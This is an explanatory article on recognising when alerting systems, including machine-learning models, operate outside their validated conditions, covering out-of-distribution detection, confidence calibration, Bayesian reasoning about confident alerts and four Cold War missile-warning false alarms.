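# Detecting when an AI alerting system is operating outside the conditions it was validated for

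## Why a confident alert can mean nothing outside tested conditions

An alerting system monitors measurements and warns people of signs of a dangerous event, such as a missile launch, an earthquake, a severe storm or a decline in a hospital patient's condition. Some of these systems follow rules written by engineers, and others use a model that learned from recorded examples. Builders test both kinds before anyone relies on them, but they can test them only with certain sensors, in certain places, and over a certain range of weather or patients. These are the system's validated conditions. Outside them, the system usually keeps producing alerts that look the same, but nobody has measured how often those alerts are right. In 1960, for example, an American warning radar that used no machine learning reported echoes from the rising Moon as a missile attack.

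### From the sensor to the person

The alerting pipeline is the chain from the sensors to the person who receives the warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous machine into four steps (sense, understand, decide, act), and an alarm on a hospital ward works similarly. Sensors on the patient record heart rate and blood oxygen. Software cleans the signals, fills short gaps and converts the readings to common units. A model turns the cleaned readings into a score, such as the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a few hours. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends a message to a nurse, who has to decide whether to leave another patient to check.

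Validation measures something different at each of these steps. Technicians compare the sensor with a reference instrument over a range of readings. Programmers feed the processing software inputs with known correct outputs. Testers count how often the model's output is right on recorded cases that were not used in training; Hodge and colleagues want these testers to be independent of the developers. Applying the threshold to the same cases gives the rates of false alarms (alerts when the event is not happening) and missed events (real events that draw no alert, or an alert that is too weak). The nurse's part is the hardest to test because a drill only roughly resembles a real night shift.

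Each of these numbers applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Hodge and colleagues connect this to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case depends on assumptions about the environment, and its guarantees no longer hold when the system leaves that environment. The assumptions can also fail while every component still passes its own test. In one of their examples, a software module uses Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit. Even if the thermometer is accurate and the model has an excellent test score, the model will still receive numbers unlike anything in its training data.

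### Three regions that are easy to confuse

"The conditions it was tested for" could refer to any of three sets of inputs, and they overlap only in part.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a list, written in advance, of the conditions under which people have decided the system should work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the European aviation regulator EASA. Under that definition, an ODD can include limits on the environment, the location and the time of day.

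In-distribution data are inputs that could have come from the same source as the training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). This boundary depends on which data the developers happened to collect.

Model scope is the set of inputs on which a model is correct enough to use. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it strictly as D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. Two models trained on the same data will generally have different scopes. Nobody can determine a model's full scope beforehand, because that would require the true answer for every possible input.

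| Mismatch | Example input | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, but out-of-distribution | A rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images | Hodge and colleagues |
| In-distribution, but outside the ODD | A runway photographed from an angle that the landing system's ODD excludes, though the training set contains such views | Dario and colleagues |
| In-distribution, but outside model scope | An unaltered test photograph of a frog that the classifier gets wrong | Guérin and colleagues |
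| Out-of-distribution, but inside model scope | A photograph of a cat at four times normal brightness, which the classifier still labels "cat" | Guérin and colleagues |

The runway example is less unusual than it looks. Dario and colleagues ran an experiment on finding runways in images from a landing aircraft. When they checked the public training set against the limits on aircraft position and attitude in their operational design domain (ODD), only 7,868 of the 12,212 images complied. They removed the rest, about 36%, before training. A team that skipped this check would have trained its model on many images of conditions that the ODD ruled out.

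"Out-of-distribution" is also a less precise term than it sounds. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier for small photographs and increased the brightness of its test images. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at two, three and four times the brightness, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being in-distribution. They recommend that researchers judge a monitor (a separate check that runs beside a model and can flag or reject its input or output) by whether it catches wrong answers, not by whether it catches unfamiliar inputs. This is good advice for photographs, since anyone can look up the right label. It is harder to follow for a missile-warning system, because its records contain almost no real attacks to check its answers against.

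*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a related paper on camera-guided landing, uses nearly the same term in a different sense. It calls an input out of model scope if the model's internal features lack the meaningful content on which its output normally depends. An image can look valid and produce a confident number but still fail this test. Engineers can run the test while the system is operating, without knowing the true answer. But passing it doesn't guarantee a correct output, because a model can detect the right features and still compute the wrong output from them.

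### How conditions drift away from the test

A distribution shift is a change between validation and use, either in the statistics of the inputs or in how the inputs relate to the event. Here, x is an input and y is the true answer.

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different (p(x) changes) but mean the same thing (p(y|x) stays the same). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A blurred lens, more fog than the designers planned for, or shipping a car built for American roads to Britain can also cause a covariate shift.

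A semantic shift changes what the inputs contain, such as when a new kind of object appears or a ward alarm starts monitoring patients with a disease that was absent from its records. If the model has no category for the new object or disease, every possible output will be wrong.

In a concept shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), stays the same, but their relation to the event, p(y|x), changes. Suppose a hospital adopts a better treatment, so that readings that used to come before a collapse now mostly come before a recovery. The alarm's inputs could look the same as before, so a check of the inputs alone would miss the change, and someone has to compare alerts with outcomes to detect it.

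Authors disagree on these labels. Hodge and colleagues class concept shift as a kind of semantic shift, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) in effect does the same. Flehmig and colleagues argue that semantic shift is the more severe threat because it invalidates the rules the model learned, whereas a well-trained model can stay reliable through a covariate shift. That reliability is not guaranteed, since a change in brightness, which is a pure covariate shift, took Guérin's classifier from 94% to 38%. Flehmig and colleagues also distinguish an outlier, which is a single odd input, from drift, which is a run of them. This matters in practice because drift leaves a statistical trace that a single input cannot.

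### Why confidence can rise far from the data

In one very common model design, confidence can rise towards certainty as inputs become strange. If confidence always fell on such inputs, the alert threshold would handle most of these problems.

A typical classifier first computes a score for each class. It then applies a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters:

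confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%.

Suppose a toy warning system has one sensor reading, x, and all its training readings were between 0 and 4. After training, it scores "event" as 1.5x − 2 and "no event" as 0.5x, and its confidence depends on the gap between them, x − 2. At x = 4, the edge of the training data, the system reports an event with 88% confidence. At x = 9, more than twice any training reading, confidence is 99.9%. At x = 22, the gap is 20 and confidence is 99.9999998%. A reading of 22 might mean that the sensor has broken, but the calculation doesn't account for that, because it extends the straight lines fitted between 0 and 4 to any reading.

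Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network can become almost certain about inputs far from anything it was trained on. The units in such a network pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a ray. The ray cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually stay in one region. From that point each score changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit and the softmax confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided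 that no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

They also multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two object-recognition networks, and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence that divides all scores by a constant, does not help, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit after division.

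The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. However, they constructed those images deliberately, so the result provides little evidence about how often a working camera would produce similar ones.

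Later work has found unbounded growth in newer kinds of networks and a theoretical way to prevent it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3 using GELU, a smoother unit that is standard in current transformer models. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without bound on both sides of that range. Given x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100, where the right answer is 40,000. These networks output a quantity rather than a class, but the same kind of growth widens the gap between scores in a softmax classifier. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer-normalisation step, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input strays. A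 bounded output can still be wrong and highly confident, since a softmax gap of only 7 gives 99.9% confidence.

Another fix treats the network's weights as uncertain quantities. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, found that doing this for the last layer alone was enough to fix the overconfidence. But their follow-up later that year, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), reported that such networks can still be overconfident very far from the data, because their uncertainty does not grow fast enough with distance. It proposes an add-on that makes the uncertainty grow faster.

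*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that networks grow more confident as inputs become less familiar. Across eight datasets of images and text, networks with many-dimensional inputs tended to drift towards one constant answer as the inputs became stranger. That answer was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The researchers attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that the output depends mostly on fixed internal constants. Inputs that an attacker had crafted to deceive the network were an exception.

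A drift like this is reassuring in a classifier with ten equally common classes, because the best guess it can make without using the input is 10% for each class. But in an alerting system where one training example in a thousand was a real event, the best such guess is "no event" with 99.9% confidence, and a network that falls back on it will miss the event while reporting high confidence. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point, calling the constant answer in some respects more dangerous than the runaway one because it looks plausible.

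Softmax confidence still has some value as a warning sign. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that it scored 75% to 99% at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, where guessing would score 50%. Its failures came less from extrapolation along a ray than from overlap, in which the network's last layer represented an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one. The theorem shows that extrapolation can produce confident mistakes, but overlap is probably the more common cause.

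Some models make worse mistakes than others under ordinary disturbances. The usual measure is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other corruptions. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 on clean images. Under cloud at the third severity grade, it rose to 0.44 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. At the highest cloud severity, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, and a rule that discarded low-confidence answers would have kept nearly all the answers. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models fixed this.

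*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports more encouraging results for current general-purpose vision models. They tended to be underconfident on familiar images, so a shift away from those images moved them towards good calibration or only slightly past it, while older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Both results can be true because a model that starts underconfident has some margin before it becomes overconfident, but the size of that margin was also measured under particular conditions.

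### What the stated confidence leaves out

Suppose a pipeline is perfectly calibrated in its validated conditions and reports an event with confidence 0.999. That number is the probability of the event given the alert and assuming the pipeline is working within those conditions. The reader wants the probability given the alert alone, whether or not those conditions hold.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how a possible flaw in a scientific argument affects the risk estimate based on it. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, which holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the published figure,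 and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The paper notes that doubt about the argument also lowers extremely high probabilities.

A confident alert is a case of an extremely high probability. Write V for "the pipeline is within its validated conditions". Then

P(event | alert) = P(event | alert, V) × P(V | alert) + P(event | alert, not V) × P(not V | alert)

An alert is itself evidence about V, so P(V | alert) can be much lower than the general probability that the conditions are valid. When real events are very rare, a working pipeline hardly ever alerts, while a pipeline outside its conditions may do so often. It is therefore a mistake to use the general probability in place of P(V | alert). If the conditions are valid 99.9% of the time, that substitution gives 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, which makes the alert seem almost as reliable as if the conditions were known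 to be valid.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Let the prior chance of invalid conditions be 0.001 at any given check. In invalid conditions the pipeline alerts half the time, and in valid conditions once in a million checks. Suppose also that an alert in invalid conditions carries no information, so that the event then has only its background probability of one in a million. The two ways of getting an alert compare as follows:

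- Invalid conditions and an alert: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- Valid conditions and an alert: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

Invalid conditions therefore account for 0.0005 out of about 0.000501, or 99.8% of all alerts. The formula then gives 0.999 × 0.002 plus a negligible second term. The probability of the event is about 0.2%, even though the alert shows 99.9% and the pipeline was perfectly calibrated in testing.

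The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one number and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Chance that conditions are invalid, given the alert | Chance of the event, given the alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Conditions are invalid once in a million checks | 33% | 67% |
| In invalid conditions, the pipeline alerts once in a thousand checks | 50% | 50% |
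| Invalid conditions make alerts no more frequent | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| In valid conditions, the pipeline alerts at one check in ten | 0.5% | about 99% |
| In invalid conditions, one alert in ten is right | 99.8% | 10% |

The effect comes mostly from the ratio between the two alert rates, which is 500,000 to 1 in the original example and far outweighs the prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 that anything is wrong with the conditions. A system built to detect an event that may take decades to occur is very exposed to this effect, while a ward alarm that goes off several times a day for good reasons is in little danger from it. The alert rate in invalid conditions is also the hardest number to get from validation, since by definition nobody tested there.

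In the same example, by contrast, a check that produces no alert only lowers the chance of invalid conditions from 0.1% to 0.05%. If a pipeline fails by no longer producing alerts, its operators get almost no hint, whereas a burst of improbable alerts at least gives them a reason to be suspicious.

The most doubtful assumption is that an alert outside validated conditions carries no information, because the event itself can cause those conditions. For example, a very large earthquake can push instruments beyond their tested range. In that case, P(event | alert, not V) may be close to 1, and an operator who dismissed the alert because of the 0.2% figure would probably be ignoring a real emergency.

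## Four missile-warning false alarms and what exposed them

No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false, and the officers who receive these warnings get a lot of practice doubting them. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which American commanders discussed a detection that might threaten North America. The commanders held another 3,703 conferences over the same 18 months on routine matters, such as a sensor being moved. Only four alarms went on to the next stage, which brings in more senior people, and nobody has ever convened the final stage, which brings in the president.

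The four cases below, three American and one Soviet, are among the best-documented serious false alarms. Engineers wrote all the rules for these systems, so none of them learned from data. In each case, though, a condition arose that the pipeline's builders had not planned for, and the pipeline kept producing alerts in the usual form.

### Thule, 1960: the rising Moon

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) scanned the northern approaches for Soviet missiles from three radar sites in Greenland, Alaska and England. The Greenland site, at Thule, reached initial operational capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later, radar echoes from the rising Moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges missile warnings.

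According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the Air Force asked in its 1957 requirement for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the Moon. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith later used this kind of gap in an argument about specifications. The omission is easier to understand because such powerful radars were new. In an April 1961 assessment, the Pentagon's research office, DDRE (1961), noted that a radar echo from the Moon had been considered remarkable only a few years before, but such echoes were now numerous and powerful.

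Each of the four antennas at Thule projected two flat fans of radar energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan, then the upper one, and the computers would use its position, course and speed to estimate where it would land. The radar had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, while the Moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away. The Moon probably looked close because a radar of this type calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. If the radar has sent more pulses by then, the computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object far too near.

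Thule also lacked a second type of radar that might have helped. The original plans included it to follow individual objects and reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed it to save money. Construction of the first one at Thule began that month. Tests of the existing equipment continued until the end of December.

The computers predicted no impact points, which Ray cites as the reason NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, also reports that there were no predicted impact points, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues put the echoes in one fan, but Ray says the Moon entered the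 lower fan and reached the upper one 20 minutes later.

A 20-minute gap would have been a strong clue, because a missile's whole flight from the Soviet Union took an estimated 33 to 46 minutes. But BMEWS could give as little as 15 minutes of warning, so an officer who waited for the second crossing might still have been waiting when the missiles hit.

Later retellings are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and notes that accounts of the reaction range from calm to a "sense of panic". Neither official history contains the 99.9 percent figure. Someone may have converted "alarm level five" into a percentage, but an alarm level is not a probability, and nobody in 1960 could have measured how often a level-five alarm was right.

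Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles and a maximum alert. The most alarming version, in a book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, says aircraft scrambled and crews fuelled missiles for 20 minutes. That book is a poor source for these details because it calls the radar "White Alice", which according to Ray was a communications network in Alaska.

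*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a former Thule technician, is harder to dismiss because he knew the equipment. He writes that the angles and speeds of the returns did not fit the computer's model of a threat, but that their number overwhelmed it and triggered thousands of warnings to NORAD. He also implies that targets appeared on the display of predicted impact areas, which contradicts both histories. But he probably heard the story second-hand, because he describes himself as one of the newly arrived technicians for the tracking radar, which was not finished until July 1961. He also writes that NORAD locked the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, although its headquarters did not open there until 1966.

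Even the colourful television re-creation described in Time's *Television Actuals* had computers that showed no impact points, so the evidence for that clue is fairly good. The evidence that everyone stayed calm is weaker because it comes from official studies that may have used the same records, and the Air Defense Command produced one of those studies itself.

Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, gave another account. In it, Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian officer in charge at NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Khrushchev was and was told he was in New York. That made a Soviet attack on the United States seem inconceivable. Neither official history includes this exchange.

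Engineers then stopped echoes from the Moon from reaching the computer. McManus describes a device called the Moon Gater, which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. Operators switched it on when they expected the Moon to rise in a radar sector. This stopped the false alarms from the Moon, but others soon appeared. Vehicles driving near the antennas and test equipment used in maintenance produced spurious reports until engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then began to set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at the Alaskan site, so engineers made another modification in July 1961.

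### NORAD, 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre showed a mass missile attack. The data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and it should not have reached the live displays.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeats that version. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that it was a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

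A check for unusual inputs might well have passed this data, because programmers had written the simulation to resemble a real attack. The software's design and the people downstream both relied on the false assumption that anything on the live displays had come from a sensor.

The evidence that the alarm was false therefore came from outside the displays. Officers checked the raw data from the early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and found no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Ten fighters took off during the alert, as did the aircraft from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

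The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the quoted passage gives no date. The story fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well, since that one began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and showed false missile counts full of twos. Only Gates's remark that the cause was an exercise tape doesn't fit.

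NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of testing on the live system before the alarm and had asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, records that the Air Force afterwards spent $16 million on a separate test centre with equivalent computers, where programmers could develop software and deliberately overload it. Test data could no longer reach the displays by the same route, and GAO expected the centre to prevent the same failure from recurring.

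### NORAD, 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next failure began in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to other command posts. NORAD transmitted messages continuously so recipients could tell the lines were working. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but they normally showed "000" for the number of missiles launched.

In June 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment began changing some of the zeros in routine line-check messages to twos. The affected digits and the command posts that received them varied at random. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can change a zero to a two. Because of how the messages were designed, that error was enough to turn a line check into a report of an attack.

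At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received indications of submarine-launched missiles.

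Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave them three reasons:

- The sensors had detected nothing. SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD, and only the NORAD line showed missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

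An internal NORAD paper from July 1980, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications*, lists similar evidence, including sudden jumps to very large missile counts. It also records a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May, six days before bomber crews started their engines. On that day, two command posts displayed different numbers of missiles and two others displayed none.

Recognising the error did not immediately stop the response. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a more senior conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the procedures for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

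NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault. The false reports came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip but could not reproduce the failure in later tests.

The repairs dealt with more than the chip:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Line checks looked like attack warnings with zeros in them | A different format that reports only the state of the line |
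| Nothing compared the outgoing message with the data that went into it | Software that traces each message through its preparation, and an error-detecting code |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever a real warning goes out |
| SAC alerted its crews at any indication of attack | Under most conditions, the duty officer first compares NORAD's data with the direct sensor data |

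The error-detecting code is a number calculated from the contents of a message and sent along with it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that something changed on the way. This would catch many random transmission faults, but it would not have helped in 1979, when the computers could have sent the simulated attack without error.

### Serpukhov-15, 1983: sunlight on high cloud

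Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet bunker south of Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile. More warnings followed, until the system had reported five launches. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to validate such warnings before they went to the main early-warning centre.

The satellites were part of a system called Oko, "eye" in Russian. They carried infrared sensors to detect hot missile exhaust, and travelled in long elliptical orbits that reached about 32,000 km above northern Europe. From there they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth. Forden and colleagues describe two advantages of this angle. A rising missile soon appears against black space, where it is easy to see. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud has to pass through a long stretch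 of air, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it at the wavelengths the researchers believe the sensors used.

What probably went wrong is a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, who call part of it a guess. They calculate that a line from the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the Sun at the moment of the alarm. If there were scattered clouds high above the base, three things then followed:

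1. The clouds lay above most of the air that would normally absorb their reflected light.
2. The Sun, the clouds and the satellite were close to a straight line, as can happen near the autumn equinox.
3. At such a shallow angle the clouds acted like mirrors. Instead of scattering sunlight in every direction, they sent much of it towards the satellite.

The sensor would then have received bright infrared light from a missile field, as it would during a launch. As different clouds reflected the light, the system reported further launches. If this explanation is right, the viewing angle the designers chose to suppress reflections made this reflection much stronger.

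Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, also attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. He co-wrote the earlier article, so this is not fully independent support. The satellite's position and the direction of the Sun can be calculated, but the clouds are inferred.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He later said he also doubted the alarm because the system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and because ground radar had shown nothing after several minutes.

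He had good reason to doubt the system. Podvig writes that Oko had suffered satellite malfunctions and software problems for years, and that these continued after it went on combat duty in 1982. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union needed its warning system to detect a large attack, not isolated launches. A report of five missiles was therefore outside the system's main task.

The fact that the radars detected nothing was much weaker evidence, because they would also have detected nothing in the first several minutes after a real launch from Montana. They could detect a missile only after it had risen above their horizon, which would give at most about 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites.

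In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Forden and colleagues describe a satellite over the eastern Atlantic, apparently in use from that year, as a backup that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight reflected towards one satellite would miss the other, so at least one would always have a clear view. Engineers also changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

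Soviet satellites sent nearly all of their raw data to the ground, while American satellites discarded most of theirs in orbit. This gave Soviet engineers a long record of natural events that could look like missiles, which they could use in designing later systems.

### Sorting the clues

The clues fall into three groups. The first is missing corroboration, where another source should have seen the attack but did not. The second is internal inconsistency, where parts of the alert did not fit together or the alert lacked something a real attack would have produced. The third is implausible context, where the alert described an attack that made no sense given what people knew about the world.

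| Alarm | Missing corroboration | Internal inconsistency | Implausible context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | None recorded in the official histories | No predicted impact points; 20 minutes between the fans, according to Ray | Khrushchev was in New York, according to a 1961 newspaper |
| NORAD, 1979 | No launches in the raw satellite data | None recorded | None recorded |
| NORAD, 1980 | No detections on the direct sensor lines | Different numbers at different posts, in no logical sequence | None recorded |
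| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Nothing on ground radar, though it was too early to expect anything | None recorded | Only five missiles |

A lack of corroboration exposed the simulated attack of 1979, the most convincing of the four false alarms. This check can catch even a realistic false alert, but only if the second source could have detected a real attack by then and is not subject to the same error. That second condition needs its own mathematical treatment. SAC could make this check in 1980 because it received sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's faulty equipment. If all its data had passed through the same chip, only the strange numbers would have suggested a false alarm.

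Checking an alert for internal inconsistency is quicker, because the alert already contains everything needed. This works well against random faults, since a chip that changes digits at random is very unlikely to make three command posts show a plausible attack at once. But it is poor at catching faults that produce a coherent picture. It also depends on knowing what a real attack would look like, and no one has seen one.

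Implausible context is the least reliable of the three, even though the most famous decision relied on it. Petrov's reasoning depended on a belief about American strategy. A limited attack, or a small first strike meant to blind Soviet radars, would also have looked like a false alarm to him. Russian commanders faced something like this in January 1995, when their radars detected a single research rocket from Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues note that it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so it could have been the start of an attack designed to blind the radars. President Yeltsin became directly involved in assessing the alarm. Corroboration probably reassured the Russians in that case, because their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields.

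Political tension further weakens the argument from context. Relations between the superpowers were very bad in September 1983, and an officer with a different view of American intentions could have drawn a different conclusion from the same warning of five missiles.

### Brown's "human safeguards" and Sagan's objection

After the alarms of June 1980, Brown told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But he argued that the "human safeguards", the people who read and judged the data, left no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They thought the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced.

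There are good reasons for this view. In all four cases, people recognised the error using information that the automatic alert was not based on. SAC's order to start engines was also easy to reverse and would have protected the bombers if the attack had been real.

Scott Sagan, a professor at Stanford, rejected Brown's optimism in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the good outcomes depended partly on circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if there had been a serious crisis, American officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something worse. He also argued that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and that officials learned less than they should have because they preferred to blame a cheap chip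 or a person with the wrong tape.

The history of the 1979 alarm supports the second objection. Tests continued on the live computers for lack of money after NORAD's own staff had warned against it, so the failure was the organisation's rather than one operator's. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition, but less than three months later a different weakness caused the next alarm. The repairs after June 1980 went well beyond replacing a chip, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that the false events had not stopped.

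Sagan's first objection is harder to test, because nobody can rerun June 1980 during a crisis. But the record of success is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If all such alarms were equally difficult and people caught each one independently, a group that caught only 47% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching four in a row. Counting all 147 conferences on possible threats is more reassuring, because a 2% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing no failures. But most of those conferences were probably much easier than the four alarms here, and none took place when a nuclear war seemed about to begin.

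Brown's argument also covers only one kind of mistake. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts decided the data were false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. People who have correctly dismissed many false alarms may be slower to believe a true one, and their handling of false alarms can't show whether they would believe it in time.

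## Checking the pipeline against its declared operating limits

In all four false alarms, people looked for the error after an alert had appeared. A check on operating conditions can reveal a reason for doubt before then. Developers record the conditions in which they measured the pipeline's accuracy, instruments measure the same conditions while the pipeline runs, and a simple program compares the two. The program raises a flag if cᵢ < lᵢ or cᵢ > uᵢ for any condition i, where cᵢ is the current value and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that the tests covered.

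Engineers call this an ODD monitor, after the operational design domain, the written list of limits. Dario and colleagues note that most ODD monitors follow fixed rules, which makes it possible to verify and certify them. That is much harder for a monitor that has learned from data.

### What goes on the list

| Condition | Example of a limit | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Input readings | Blood oxygen between 60% and 100% | Compare each reading with the stored limits |
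| Place | Only the wards that supplied the test records | Ward code in the hospital's records |
| Time of day | 10 am to 2 pm | Clock |
| Season | Only the months that the test data cover | Calendar |
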